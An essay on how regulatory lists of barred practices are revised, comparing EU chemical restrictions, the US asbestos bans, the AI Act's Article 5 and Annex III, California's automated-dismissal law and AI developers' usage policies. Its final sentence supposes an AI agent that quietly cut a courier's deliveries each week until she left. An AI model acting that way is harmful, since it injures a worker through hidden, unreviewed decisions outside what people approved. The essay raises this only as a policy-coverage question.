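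Officials exceed the legal time limits most at the political decision stage. Hermann and colleagues report that the whole restriction procedure takes 67 months in practice, against a legal maximum of 30. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 67 months include the transition period and the 30 do not. Without that period, the procedure takes between 48 and 54 months, still well over the limit.

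Evidence of harm from automated decisions should be much quicker to collect than evidence about asbestos, which can take decades to make a worker ill. A courier knows the same day that a platform has closed her account, but the platform holds the records that show how the decision was made. A duty to log automated decisions and report those later found to be wrong would probably bring a ban forward by more than any deadline for legislators could.

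### The EU's restrictions roadmap

In April 2022 the European Commission published a roadmap with 22 priority chemicals or groups of chemicals it meant to restrict quickly. Four years later, Hermann and colleagues found that 14 of the 22 had stalled. The Commission had not started work on seven, and another seven were waiting for its draft or for the member states' vote. For the restrictions that took effect, the Commission overran its three-month limit for a draft by 13 to 47 months, and by about 25 on average.

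Both organisations campaign for stricter chemical laws and call the delays "an abuse of power", but the dates come from public registers, where anyone can check them. The review's totals need more care, because one of the 14 stalled files concerned 2,4-DNT, the explosives ingredient, which the Commission restricted in the same month the review came out, and one of the six files counted as finished, the proposal on nappies, ended without a restriction. The Commission's own count is higher. By July 2026 it had adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 and had six more in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). The counts probably differ mainly because the Commission includes restrictions, such as the one on microplastics, that were already under way before the roadmap.

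The review's most quoted figure is that the delays caused 98,355 tonnes of pollution. This is the sum of each chemical's yearly releases multiplied by the length of the Commission's delay. Lead in ammunition and fishing tackle accounts for 86% of the total, so the figure mostly reflects one case. The calculation also assumes that a restriction would have stopped all releases at once, which few restrictions do. The official estimate that 66,000 children a year lose IQ points from eating game shot with lead is a better indication of harm than the tonnage.

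The Commission says it is delayed because companies send it new information after the experts have finished, and it has to analyse this before deciding. The information is typically about costs, or about alternatives that don't work well enough. Hermann and colleagues say companies withhold it from the experts to slow the decision, and call this a well-known tactic. But companies can also be late in good faith. Airlines seem not to have known that UV-328 was still in their sealing tape until after governments had banned it. Industry also wants each restriction assessed separately, which takes time.

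In their one-year check of the roadmap, the same groups attributed delays to more mundane causes: too few staff, too little data from companies, and officials who worked on overlapping restrictions, according to *EU plan to ban up to 7,000 dangerous chemicals failing badly*, a news report reposted on e-mc2.gr. The Commission is not responsible for all of the delay on lead ammunition, because member states have also argued about it at length.

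Hazard-based listing avoids some of these steps but does not speed up the political decision. The Commission used its hazard-based shortcut for toxic substances in childcare products, and the file then stayed with the Commission for 29 months. The roadmap has even blocked other routes to regulation. ECHA stopped considering some chemicals on the roadmap for the authorisation list because a restriction was planned. A legislature that announces a future ban on an automated decision could cause the same problem if the labour inspectorate postpones its own guidance to wait for the ban.

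### Asbestos in the United States

The American ban on asbestos is the best-known example of a regulator that acted and then had to start again. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in 1979 that it would review asbestos, a heat-resistant fibre that causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. A panel examined more than a hundred studies, and in 1986 the agency concluded that the risk was unreasonable. Its final rule, *Asbestos* (1989), was to ban almost all asbestos products in stages. The agency expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives, and to cost between $450 million and $800 million.

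Companies sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The law at the time required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would control the risk adequately. The EPA had compared a total ban with taking no further action, but had not worked out how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules could save, or at what cost. The judges pointed out that banning almost any product would make the world slightly safer, so showing that a ban reduces harm could not be enough to justify one.

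They also objected that the EPA had counted only the lives saved by 2000, although a young worker exposed in 1991 might fall ill decades later. This made parts of the ban look extremely expensive. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. The agency had also refused to assess the materials that would replace asbestos, some of which were known carcinogens.

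The court sent the rule back for more work. The EPA could have redone the analysis but gave up, so it was partly responsible for the long delay that followed. According to Rothschild (2024), people long regarded the law as having no practical force after the agency lost the case and stopped using it to ban chemicals. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, including certain gaskets, replacement car brakes and equipment for making chlorine. The phase-out periods range from months to years.

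That rule is still in force. The EPA considered rewriting it in 2025 but dropped the idea that July (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the 1989 ban, dismissed every challenge to the new one because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members. A steelworkers' union, for instance, had described thousands of exposed workers without naming one. The judges did not consider whether the ban was justified. In September, another panel of the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule on the merits. That rule prohibited 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent, according to Jones (2026) in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*.

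The EPA's two asbestos bans came 35 years apart, and the agency might have avoided much of that delay by spending another year or two on the first. An agency that wanted to bar automated refusals of medical cover should expect a similar court challenge. Insurers would ask why audits, notices and easier appeals would not be enough, and the agency would need figures on each alternative. Legislatures have an easier time because courts seldom ask them to prove that a milder law would have failed. California could therefore pass SB 947 the year after the governor vetoed its predecessor, though legislators acting that quickly may have little evidence of how much the ban will help.

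### What a year means for AI

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

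At that rate, the horizon doubles about 3.3 times a year, a tenfold increase. It would double two and a half times, growing nearly sixfold, in the nine months between the signing of SB 947 and its start date. Over a six-year restriction procedure, it would double 20 times and grow by a factor of about a million.

The last figure is unreliable. A million times 27 hours is roughly 14,000 years of full-time work by one person, and it isn't clear what it would mean to test a model on such a task. The doubling time has also changed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put it at about seven months, which would give a factor of about 1,250 over six years. Two estimates published less than two years apart thus lead to factors that differ more than 800-fold.

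AI progress is hard to forecast even one year ahead. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November METR reported 27 hours, which was close to her first guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

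The measurements are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the ones the two companies observed.

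Even a perfect measure of task length would be a poor guide to which decisions software should make about people. A doctor needs perhaps ten minutes to review a refused claim, and a manager perhaps two hours to consider a dismissal. Models' time horizons passed both lengths some time ago, but a time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time, and it would be unacceptable for an insurer to wrongly refuse half its claims. In METR's 2025 paper, horizons were about five times shorter at 80% success, and even 80% is far too low for decisions about refusing surgery.

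METR's longest horizons also come from tasks with answers that a computer can check, unlike the question of whether one lost parcel in a thousand justifies dismissal. Models did worse when METR tested judgement more directly. They scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both tasks are closer to deciding a courier's case than writing code is, though neither is much like it.

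The doubling time does support the more modest point that measured error rates soon go out of date, because the software they describe is no longer used. Other facts stay true for longer. A wrongful dismissal will do about as much harm in five years as it does now, and a reviewer who has two minutes per case will probably still miss things. A proposal based mainly on such facts can still be valid at the end of a slow procedure.

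### Listing late and delisting late

*Late listing* lets a harmful practice continue, and *late delisting* keeps a ban in place after the reason for it has gone, so people lose the benefits of the practice. Chemical regulators worry mostly about late listing, because a substance like asbestos will never become safer. They delist a substance only if they learn that they were wrong about it or that the ban is no longer needed. Software can improve, so both kinds of delay matter for decisions barred because AI performs them poorly.

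Suppose platforms close 20,000 courier accounts a year. Managers would get 2% of these cases wrong, or 400, while the software gets 5% wrong, or 1,000. Each year without a ban, 600 more couriers wrongly lose their accounts than if managers decided. Suppose the software later improves until it gets only 1% wrong, or 200. Each year with the ban, 200 more couriers then wrongly lose their accounts than if the software decided, and the platforms also pay for managers.

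A slow procedure can produce both errors with one entry. If the software starts to outperform the managers in year four and the ban arrives in year six, couriers suffer 2,400 needless closures while they wait, and the ban then adds 200 more every year.

It seems better for officials to decide on time using the evidence from the consultation, and to let a company present later test results when it applies for an exemption or asks for the entry to be removed. Rechecking the evidence just before each decision would worsen the delay in practice, because it would invite the late submissions that already hold up the Commission. A platform could announce a new version of its software every time a decision was due.

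The harm from listing a decision too late is easier to see than the harm from delisting it too late. A courier whose account the software wrongly closes can complain to a journalist and name the cause. If a manager wrongly closes her account while a ban is in force, she will blame the manager, and she cannot know that the software would have cleared her. Only the company that wants to save on wages reliably asks for delisting, and legislators have reason to distrust it. Delays in delisting are therefore likely to last longer than delays in listing, even where they do as much harm.

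If legislators barred a decision on principle, it is not a mistake to keep it on the list after the software improves. Doing so means accepting that some couriers will suffer from managers' mistakes, and legislators should say this when they adopt the principle.

### Banning before the evidence is complete

Regulators can also shorten the delay by acting before the evidence is in. A *provisional ban* stops a practice for a limited period while someone collects that evidence. Campaigners at the EEB go further and call for powers to suspend a chemical's use whenever officials miss a deadline. Anca, in *EU's decade-long bureaucratic journey to stop dangerous use of chemicals*, reports that they also want authorities to be able to restrict chemicals on weaker evidence.

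Automatic suspension would give companies a reason to hand over their information early. At present they gain extra sales from every month of delay, as they also do when decisions on authorisation are late. But the rule would punish companies when officials are slow, and an official who wanted a ban without having to justify it could simply miss the deadline.

The 1989 asbestos rule illustrates a less obvious drawback of precaution, which is that the replacement for a banned product may also be dangerous. The EPA argued that it should not delay acting on a serious, well-known risk until it had measured the risk of every replacement. This is generally sensible, since a regulator who waits for complete information about substitutes will never ban anything. The judges answered that the agency could not then claim to know that its ban would make workplaces safer. Both points apply to decisions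 barred from AI, where the replacement is a person who also makes mistakes. Officials don't need a full study of human reviewers before they act, but they should at least look at a sample of the reviewers' decisions.

Whether a provisional ban is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm might be, how likely it is, and what the ban costs in the meantime. For the large employer that dismisses 1,000 people a year, a one-year ban costs €100,000 if managers spend two hours on each case and cost €50 an hour. Suppose the software might be wrongly dismissing ten people a year whom managers would have kept, and that each loses €30,000 in wages. The ban would prevent €300,000 of losses if the suspicion is correct, so its expected savings exceed its cost if the chance of that is more than one in three.

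The same calculation gives a very different answer for the online shop that refuses 10 million refunds of €15. Having staff decide them would take about 833,000 hours and cost nearly €17 million at €20 an hour, while if the software wrongly refuses 1% of customers, those customers lose €1.5 million in total. A provisional ban would therefore be a bad idea even if everyone were certain that the software made these mistakes.

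These sums count a lost job only as lost wages, which understates the case for precaution. They also leave out whether a mistake can be undone. If officials wrongly allow automated refusals of urgent surgery, some patients will die, whereas if they wrongly ban them, insurers will have paid doctors for a year of unnecessary work. That difference justifies a ban on weaker evidence for surgery than for dismissals, as long as insurers do hire the doctors. If they don't, the ban itself will harm patients by delaying their treatment.

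A provisional ban also needs an end date. If the ban lapses on that date regardless, a company that holds the records has a strong reason to withhold them until then. If the ban instead continues until the company releases its error rates, the company has a reason to release them early. The regulator should then have a fixed time to judge the figures, and the ban should end if it misses the deadline. Otherwise, officials could extend the ban indefinitely by not reviewing the figures.

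## How lists are revised

Officials can also be late in reviewing an existing list. The AI Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether to change Article 5, the list of banned practices, or Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The first assessment was due in August 2025, but the Commission did not publish it until 20 May 2026. By then the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had agreed to extend Article 5 in response to a scandal that broke almost five months after the deadline.

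### Who can change a list

How quickly a list can change depends largely on who has the power to change it.

| Route | Example | Who decides | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | Article 5 of the AI Act | The Parliament and the Council | Four months for the first addition, from the Council's draft to adoption; more than three years for the original Act |
| Delegated act | Annex III of the AI Act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Preparation, then up to six months for objections |
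| Treaty conference | The Stockholm Convention | Member governments | An expert review, then up to two years' wait for the next conference |
| Regulator's permit | California's permits for driverless cars | The regulator | As long as the regulator takes to issue an order |

A *delegated act* is a rule that the Commission makes under a power given to it by the legislators. The amended Article 97 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives the Parliament and the Council three months to object to such an act. Either can extend this period by another three months, and an objection from either stops the act. The Commission's power runs until August 2029, then renews for five years at a time unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

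The review clause, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, requires yearly reviews only during the same period. If the Parliament refused to renew the power in 2029, the Commission would no longer have to review Article 5 each year, even though it never had the power to change Article 5 by delegated act. This looks like an oversight, and a legislature copying the clause should separate the yearly reviews from the delegated power.

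The Commission could in principle add a use to Annex III within a year, but companies could still use AI for it if they met requirements such as human oversight. Adding a decision to either of the EU's two laws on barred decisions, the platform directive and Article 22 of the GDPR, takes new legislation. A court can interpret an existing entry more broadly, as the Court of Justice did when it treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision, but only after someone has sued.

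Treaty conferences revise lists slowly, even when everyone can see the problem. Governments banned the plastic additive UV-328 in 2023 but could not make an exception for aircraft until they met again in 2025.

### The first yearly review

For its first review, the Commission consulted member states, held a public consultation and examined reports of AI incidents. It questioned member states in May and June 2025, when the bans in Article 5 had applied for only three or four months. Most of the member states present saw no need to change Article 5, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many also saw no need to change Annex III.

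Their main reason was lack of experience, since authorities could not enforce the bans until August 2026 and the high-risk rules had not started to apply. This is a good reason for not judging whether the existing entries work, but a weaker one for leaving gaps alone, because a harmful practice that no entry covers will stay uncovered however well authorities enforce the list.

The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies, 56 from civil society groups and five from consumer organisations. Slightly more than 10% wanted more bans, and around 20% wanted changes to Annex III. The European Commission reported that a significant number considered the list of bans sufficient, but it counted everyone who had skipped the question as satisfied. The consultation was mainly about how to apply the high-risk rules, so many respondents may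 have had no opinion on Article 5.

The incidents came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor uses AI to collect reports from public sources, mainly the news. It listed 3,791 incidents between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. The Commission set aside almost half because they fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright. About 10% involved AI in products such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles, which another part of the Act covers. The Commission also excluded risks that had not yet harmed anyone.

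That left about 30%, or roughly 1,140 incidents, for closer examination. Some 760 concerned practices that Article 5 banned or perhaps should ban, and the other 380 fell within the areas of Annex III. The Commission avoided exact proportions after this point because the monitor's short summaries often lacked the detail needed to classify an incident.

News reports capture some harms much better than others. A newspaper will report a faked nude photograph of an actress, but rarely that a courier has lost her account, and she may not know that software closed it. Such a monitor would probably have counted Cigna's 300,000 refusals in two months as a single incident, at least nine years after the company began using the system. The ratio of 760 to 380 therefore reflects what journalists cover more than where AI does most harm. A reviewer would learn more about barred decisions from companies'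 own records of decisions they later reversed.

The review identified one potential gap in Article 5, for systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. It also listed uses to monitor, several of which are decisions about people. Respondents had pointed out that Annex III does not clearly cover software that screens tenants, and that it covers life and health insurance but not motor or disability insurance. Others were concerned about AI in debt collection, or about systems that read migrants' emotions. The Commission promised to watch these uses but did not say what evidence would lead it to act.

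The review's incident data were almost a year old when it appeared, but the gap was already visible in them, and respondents had raised the problem of nude images by July 2025. A review published on time could therefore have warned of the gap months before the scandal. It is less clear that anyone would have acted on it, since the Commission's only firm duty each year is to assess the lists and submit its findings.

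### The first addition to Article 5

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok a new image-editing feature. Users of the social network X were soon using it to make realistic sexualised pictures of real women and girls. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) cites an estimate by AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, that they made at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January.

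On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to ban AI nudity apps under the AI Act, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). A bill to amend the Act, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the rules, was already under negotiation. The Commission's proposal did not include such a ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

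The Commission told the members in March that it had examined whether the Act banned these systems and "concluded that they would not" be covered, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026). France and Spain had been pressing for a ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole bill unless it included one. The Council added a ban to its position on 10 March, and the main groups in the Parliament agreed on one the next day.

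The two institutions reached a deal on 7 May, the date of the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The member states' ambassadors approved it on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). The review that noted the gap came out a week later. The European Parliament passed the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release. The regulation followed on 8 July, and the ban took effect on 2 December, about eleven months after the change to Grok.

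That is very fast for EU legislation, but legislators had an unusually strong reason to hurry. The bill's most urgent purpose was to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. It came into force six days before that date. The Irish member Barry Andrews told The Irish Times in March, "There is one opportunity", meaning the talks on this bill. If the scandal had broken in August, there might have been no suitable bill to amend.

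Despite the hurry, Cuatrecasas observes that the final text defines what triggers the ban in more detail than either institution's first version. The ban does not cover cartoonish pictures or edits that reveal no more than the original, such as brightening a photograph. The European Parliament and Council of the EU also explain that testers may generate illegal material to check a system's safeguards where national law permits it.

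The scandal led to a law sooner than the scheduled review did, but scandals are a poor way to choose entries. This one involved pictures that anyone could recognise as abusive and that hardly any politician would defend. Automated tenant screening produces no such pictures, and a refused tenant may never learn that software was involved. Legislators who wait for scandals will probably ban visible harms quickly and neglect less visible ones.

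The Commission's work for the review may still have mattered. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported the Commission's letter and the state of the review together. According to The Next Web, the letter's admission of a gap gave the amendment its political impetus. The letter was only a few lines long, but it was sent while a bill was open to amendment and probably had more effect than the full review two months later. Reviewers could therefore publish each finding when it is ready.

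The new entry bans a use of AI no matter how much a person directs the system. It is therefore weak evidence of how fast EU legislators could bar autonomous software from making a particular decision. Employers and insurers would have more to lose from that kind of ban and would presumably resist it.

### Removing an entry

The Commission can also take a use off Annex III. Article 7(3), as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets two conditions for this *delisting*. The use must no longer pose any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and removing it must not lower the overall level of protection under EU law.

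Removing a use from the list is harder than keeping one off it. To add a use, the Commission compares its risk with that of the uses already listed, but to remove one, it must find that no significant risk remains. Suppose the Commission scores risk from 0 to 10 and compares new uses with the listed average of 6. A new use that scores 5 would stay off the list, while a listed use whose score has fallen to 3 would stay on if 3 still counts as significant.

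This treats the milder use more strictly, but it keeps the list more stable. If the two thresholds were the same, a use near the line could move on and off the list with each new version of the software, and companies would have to build and dismantle their safeguards each time. However, outdated entries accumulate. If the Commission compares new uses with the mildest entry instead of the average, an outdated entry at 3 means that every new use scoring 3 or more also qualifies for the list.

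The second condition is hard to meet. Removing a use from Annex III ends the Act's special requirements for it, which lowers protection unless another law imposes similar ones or the requirements were achieving nothing. A use may also have become safe because of the requirements. A regulator who sees few wrongful rejections by hiring software cannot tell from that alone whether the software is good or human overseers are catching its mistakes.

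The same problem is worse for barred decisions, since software that may not decide alone has no record of doing so. One solution is a *shadow test*, in which managers go on making the decisions while the software records what it would have done, without showing the managers. An independent panel then examines a sample of the cases where the software and the managers disagreed. This would give a regulator the error rates it needs without exposing any courier to the software's mistakes. It would miss problems that appear only when the software makes the decisions, such as customers learning which complaints get a courier dismissed.

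The Act also provides a narrower way to loosen Annex III, through exceptions. A system that only performs a minor procedural task, for example, can be exempt from the high-risk requirements. The Commission may add exceptions if it has concrete and reliable evidence that the systems concerned pose no significant risk. It must delete an exception if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Requiring deletions but not additions seems a sensible default when the people affected have little influence over the Commission.

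The Act contains no test for removing a ban from Article 5. Legislators could repeal one for any reason, although most respondents to the consultation did not ask them to.

### Loosening the rules around an entry

Governments have recently loosened several sets of AI rules without using a removal test of this kind. The regulation that extended Article 5 also postponed the requirements for uses in Annex III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Software that sorts job applicants is still on the list, but the listing has little practical effect for sixteen more months. Legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, so companies know when the delay ends.

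The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, which had allowed solely automated decisions with serious effects only under a contract, a law or explicit consent. A British platform can now let software close a courier's account on almost any lawful ground for handling her data. It must tell her about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. The stricter rule still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

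This is a large change for the courier, who had some protection before the decision and now has to act after it. The British law also gives ministers a new power to make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect. A minister could rule that a reviewer who spends two seconds on a case is not meaningfully involved, or could exempt a class of decisions. Either would be quicker than passing a new Act.

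The EU may loosen Article 22 too, though less than the UK did. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would widen the contract exception and turn the article from a right into a statement of when companies may automate. The proposal is part of a separate bill on data law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that governments had agreed their position on that bill. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the Council still had to negotiate with the Parliament. The old wording of Article 22 still applies.

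The United States replaced its federal list fastest. In memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget listed uses of AI that it presumed could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply safeguards to those uses or stop them. For uses that affected rights, one safeguard was to let people choose a human instead, where practicable. President Trump ordered a revision on 23 January 2025, and 70 days later the office replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21.

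The new memorandum merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI and kept a list of uses presumed to be high-impact, along with human oversight and appeals. It dropped the opt-out and gave agencies another year to comply. The original safeguards had been compulsory for about four months. An executive memorandum doesn't need a legislature's approval, so it is easy to issue and easy for a later president to replace.

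Politicians defended these changes mainly as reducing burdens on organisations or encouraging the use of AI. None of the changes depended on tests showing that software had become better than people at the decisions concerned. Strict conditions such as those in Article 7(3) bind only the official who has to apply them, and a legislature can avoid them by changing a date, a definition or a default. A drafter cannot prevent that, but recording the reason for each entry would let the public see whether a later change addresses that reason.

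### California's second attempt

A list can also be revised before it becomes law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, California's first bill on automated dismissal, in October 2025. He objected that it restricted employers too broadly and required them to notify workers about the use of even harmless tools. The successor bill, SB 947, requires an employer that relied primarily on an automated system to say so when it announces a disciplinary decision.

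The ban in SB 947 is also narrower, and legislators dropped self-employed workers from the bill. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, less than a year after the veto. It takes effect in July 2027, while SB 7 would have applied from January 2026 under California's usual rule.

A veto with reasons is more useful to drafters than a bill that fails in committee, because they know which objections to answer. But drafters who revise a bill to satisfy one governor learn what he will accept, which may have little to do with how many workers software wrongly dismisses. Most of the differences between the two bills make the law less demanding for employers. Those concessions may have been worth making to get any ban at all, and the legislature can extend SB 947 later if employers' records show that it is too weak.

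### Restricting a permit

California also regulates the driverless taxi company Waymo, which needs the state's permission to operate there. On 11 November 2026 the state barred its cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

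The regulator could act before anyone was hurt and without writing a rule for every driverless car in California. It could also limit the restriction to the place where the problem had occurred, and a week later Waymo's cars were still driving on city streets.

Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that is right, keeping the cars off freeways could cause more injuries than it prevents if people drive themselves instead. But an average over all miles is weak evidence about how the cars behave at freeway closures, which are rare and potentially very dangerous. A regulator could reasonably accept the average and still want the fault in how the cars handle closures fixed before allowing them on freeways.

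The same reasoning applies to the courier. A platform's software might be more accurate than its managers overall and still dismiss every courier whose scanner breaks. A regulator who could restrict a permit would stop the software from deciding cases that rest on scanner records and let it decide the rest. The platform directive provides no such permit and bars software from deciding any of these cases.

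### Listing what is allowed

A permit system is usually faster to tighten than a list of barred decisions. The list leaves everything else legal, so companies can go on using a new practice while officials make the case against it. Under a permit system, nothing is legal without permission, and a company that loses permission has to make the case for getting it back.

A permit system tends to be slower to loosen, because a company with excellent software has to apply and wait. The Commission's late decisions under REACH show how long that can take. REACH applicants could keep using a substance in the meantime, so those delays also show that a permit system can be slow to tighten as well. California's system is quick to tighten because the state can restrict a permit that is already in use.

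The greater obstacle to approving every version is the workload. If 1,000 companies each wanted software to make one kind of barred decision, and each updated its software every four weeks, the regulator would receive 13,000 applications a year. At two working days each, reviewing them would occupy about 120 full-time staff. California has far fewer driverless car companies to supervise, and a mistake by one of their cars can kill someone, so close supervision is easier to justify there.

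A legislature could combine the two kinds of list by barring software from deciding dismissals and letting a regulator keep a short list of exceptions, such as suspending drivers whose licences have expired. The regulator could withdraw an exception within days if a platform's software started misreading dates, while the legislature would still control the ban itself. The law should limit exceptions to defined types of case and require the regulator to publish the evidence for each one, to stop a friendly regulator from gradually permitting everything.

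### Building revision into the list

The simplest way to plan for revision is to give an entry an expiry date. Legislators must then decide again whether they want the ban, which suits entries based on software's poor performance. But a ban can also lapse because nobody remembered to renew it. The Commission's first review was more than nine months late, and if Article 5 had been set to expire whenever a review was overdue, all its bans would have lapsed in August 2025.

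A *review date* is safer for established entries, but missing it needs to have some consequence. For example, once a review was overdue, any company could gain the right to have its own test results examined within six months. The ban would stay in force, but officials would have a reason to finish the review, to avoid a queue of individual cases. An entry based on principle needs neither device, although legislators may still want to discuss it occasionally.

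A *watch list* names decisions that officials are concerned about but have not barred. The Commission's list of uses to monitor is a start, but listing a use gives companies no new duties. REACH's candidate list is stronger because suppliers, though they can still sell a product that contains a listed substance, have to tell business customers if the substance makes up more than 0.1% of the product's weight. A watch list for decisions could similarly require companies that screen tenants to report how many people their software rejected and how many of those rejections a person later reversed. Officials would then have these figures at the next review.

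They should also announce which figures would lead them to propose a ban. Otherwise a use can stay on the watch list for years, as the EU's priority chemicals did on its restrictions roadmap, while everyone assumes someone is dealing with it.

An *incident trigger* starts a review once a set amount of harm has come to light. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to property and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One death could reasonably trigger a review of software that refuses patients surgery. Decisions that do smaller harm to more people need a numerical threshold, and complaints are a poor basis for it.

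Suppose a platform closes 5,000 accounts a quarter, and one in twenty wrongly dismissed couriers complains to the regulator. The software would have to get 1,000 cases wrong, an error rate of 20%, to reach a trigger of 50 justified complaints. At an error rate of 5%, the regulator would receive about twelve complaints and would not act.

A random sample works much better. If an inspector checks 200 closures each quarter and opens a review when at least eight are wrong, software with a 5% error rate will trigger a review nearly four times in five, compared with about one time in twenty for software with a 2% error rate. This means checking 800 files a year, which is manageable for a large platform but excessive for a firm that dismisses ten people.

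An *emergency entry* is used when a harm is too urgent for a review first. It takes effect at once and lasts for a limited time while officials prepare a permanent rule. Article 129 of REACH lets a member state restrict a chemical provisionally if it has good reason to think that people or the environment need urgent protection. The Commission then has 60 days to approve the measure or make the state withdraw it. If the Commission approves a restriction, the state must propose an EU-wide restriction within three months.

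France used this power in 2013 against ammonium salts in cellulose insulation, which could release ammonia gas into people's homes. The Commission approved the French measure that October. The EU adopted its own restriction in 2016, but it did not bar the products until July 2018, so French residents were protected about five years before people elsewhere in the EU.

The AI Act gives the Commission no comparable way to add an emergency entry to Article 5. For barred decisions, a labour inspectorate could issue a 90-day order stopping software from closing accounts if a sample showed many wrongful closures. The order should lapse unless the inspectorate files a full proposal within that time, and it should not be renewable on the same evidence. Otherwise the inspectorate could keep a ban in force for years without a vote by any legislature.

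## Lists that companies set for AI agents

A company that sells AI can revise its own list in weeks. An AI agent that a business uses may be subject to three company lists at once. For example, a delivery platform might build an anti-fraud agent on a model it rents from a developer. The developer's *usage policy* sets what its customers may do with the model. The agent's software also has a *built-in list* of actions that it blocks outright or holds for a person's approval. The platform may also have an *internal policy* on which decisions its staff may leave to the agent.

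A usage policy can require a manager at a platform to approve every closure of a courier's account, but the policy is only a contract, and the agent can still close an account without her approval. A built-in list can prevent that, for instance by keeping the account-closing tool locked until she approves, but it does not ensure that she reads the courier's file first. Only the platform can do much to ensure she reads it, by giving her enough time and checking her work.

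### What three developers require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" if nobody supervises them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a "qualified person" to "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and that person must have the authority to change it.

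| Developer | Date of the policy | What a person must do | Areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In force since 20 November 2026 | Review | Twelve, including employment, housing, insurance and migration |
| Anthropic | In force since 12 November 2026 | Review, with relevant training or experience and any licence the law requires | Eleven, including employment, housing, insurance and credit |
| Google | Last modified 17 December 2024 | Supervise | Seven examples, including employment, healthcare and social welfare |

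"Supervision" is probably the weakest of these requirements. A manager who looks at a weekly chart of closed accounts is arguably supervising the software, even if she hasn't reviewed any individual cases. Google's entry also appears, oddly, in a list of content that users may not generate or distribute, although a dismissal is a decision rather than content.

Anthropic's version reads most like a statute. It also requires the customer to tell the person affected that AI was involved. But it sets no minimum review time and doesn't require testing whether reviewers catch mistakes, even though they often defer to the machine.

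Its entry on employment covers dismissal and changes to a worker's shifts, hours or pay, so it would probably cover the agent that gave a courier slightly fewer deliveries every week until she left, if a self-employed courier counts as a "worker".

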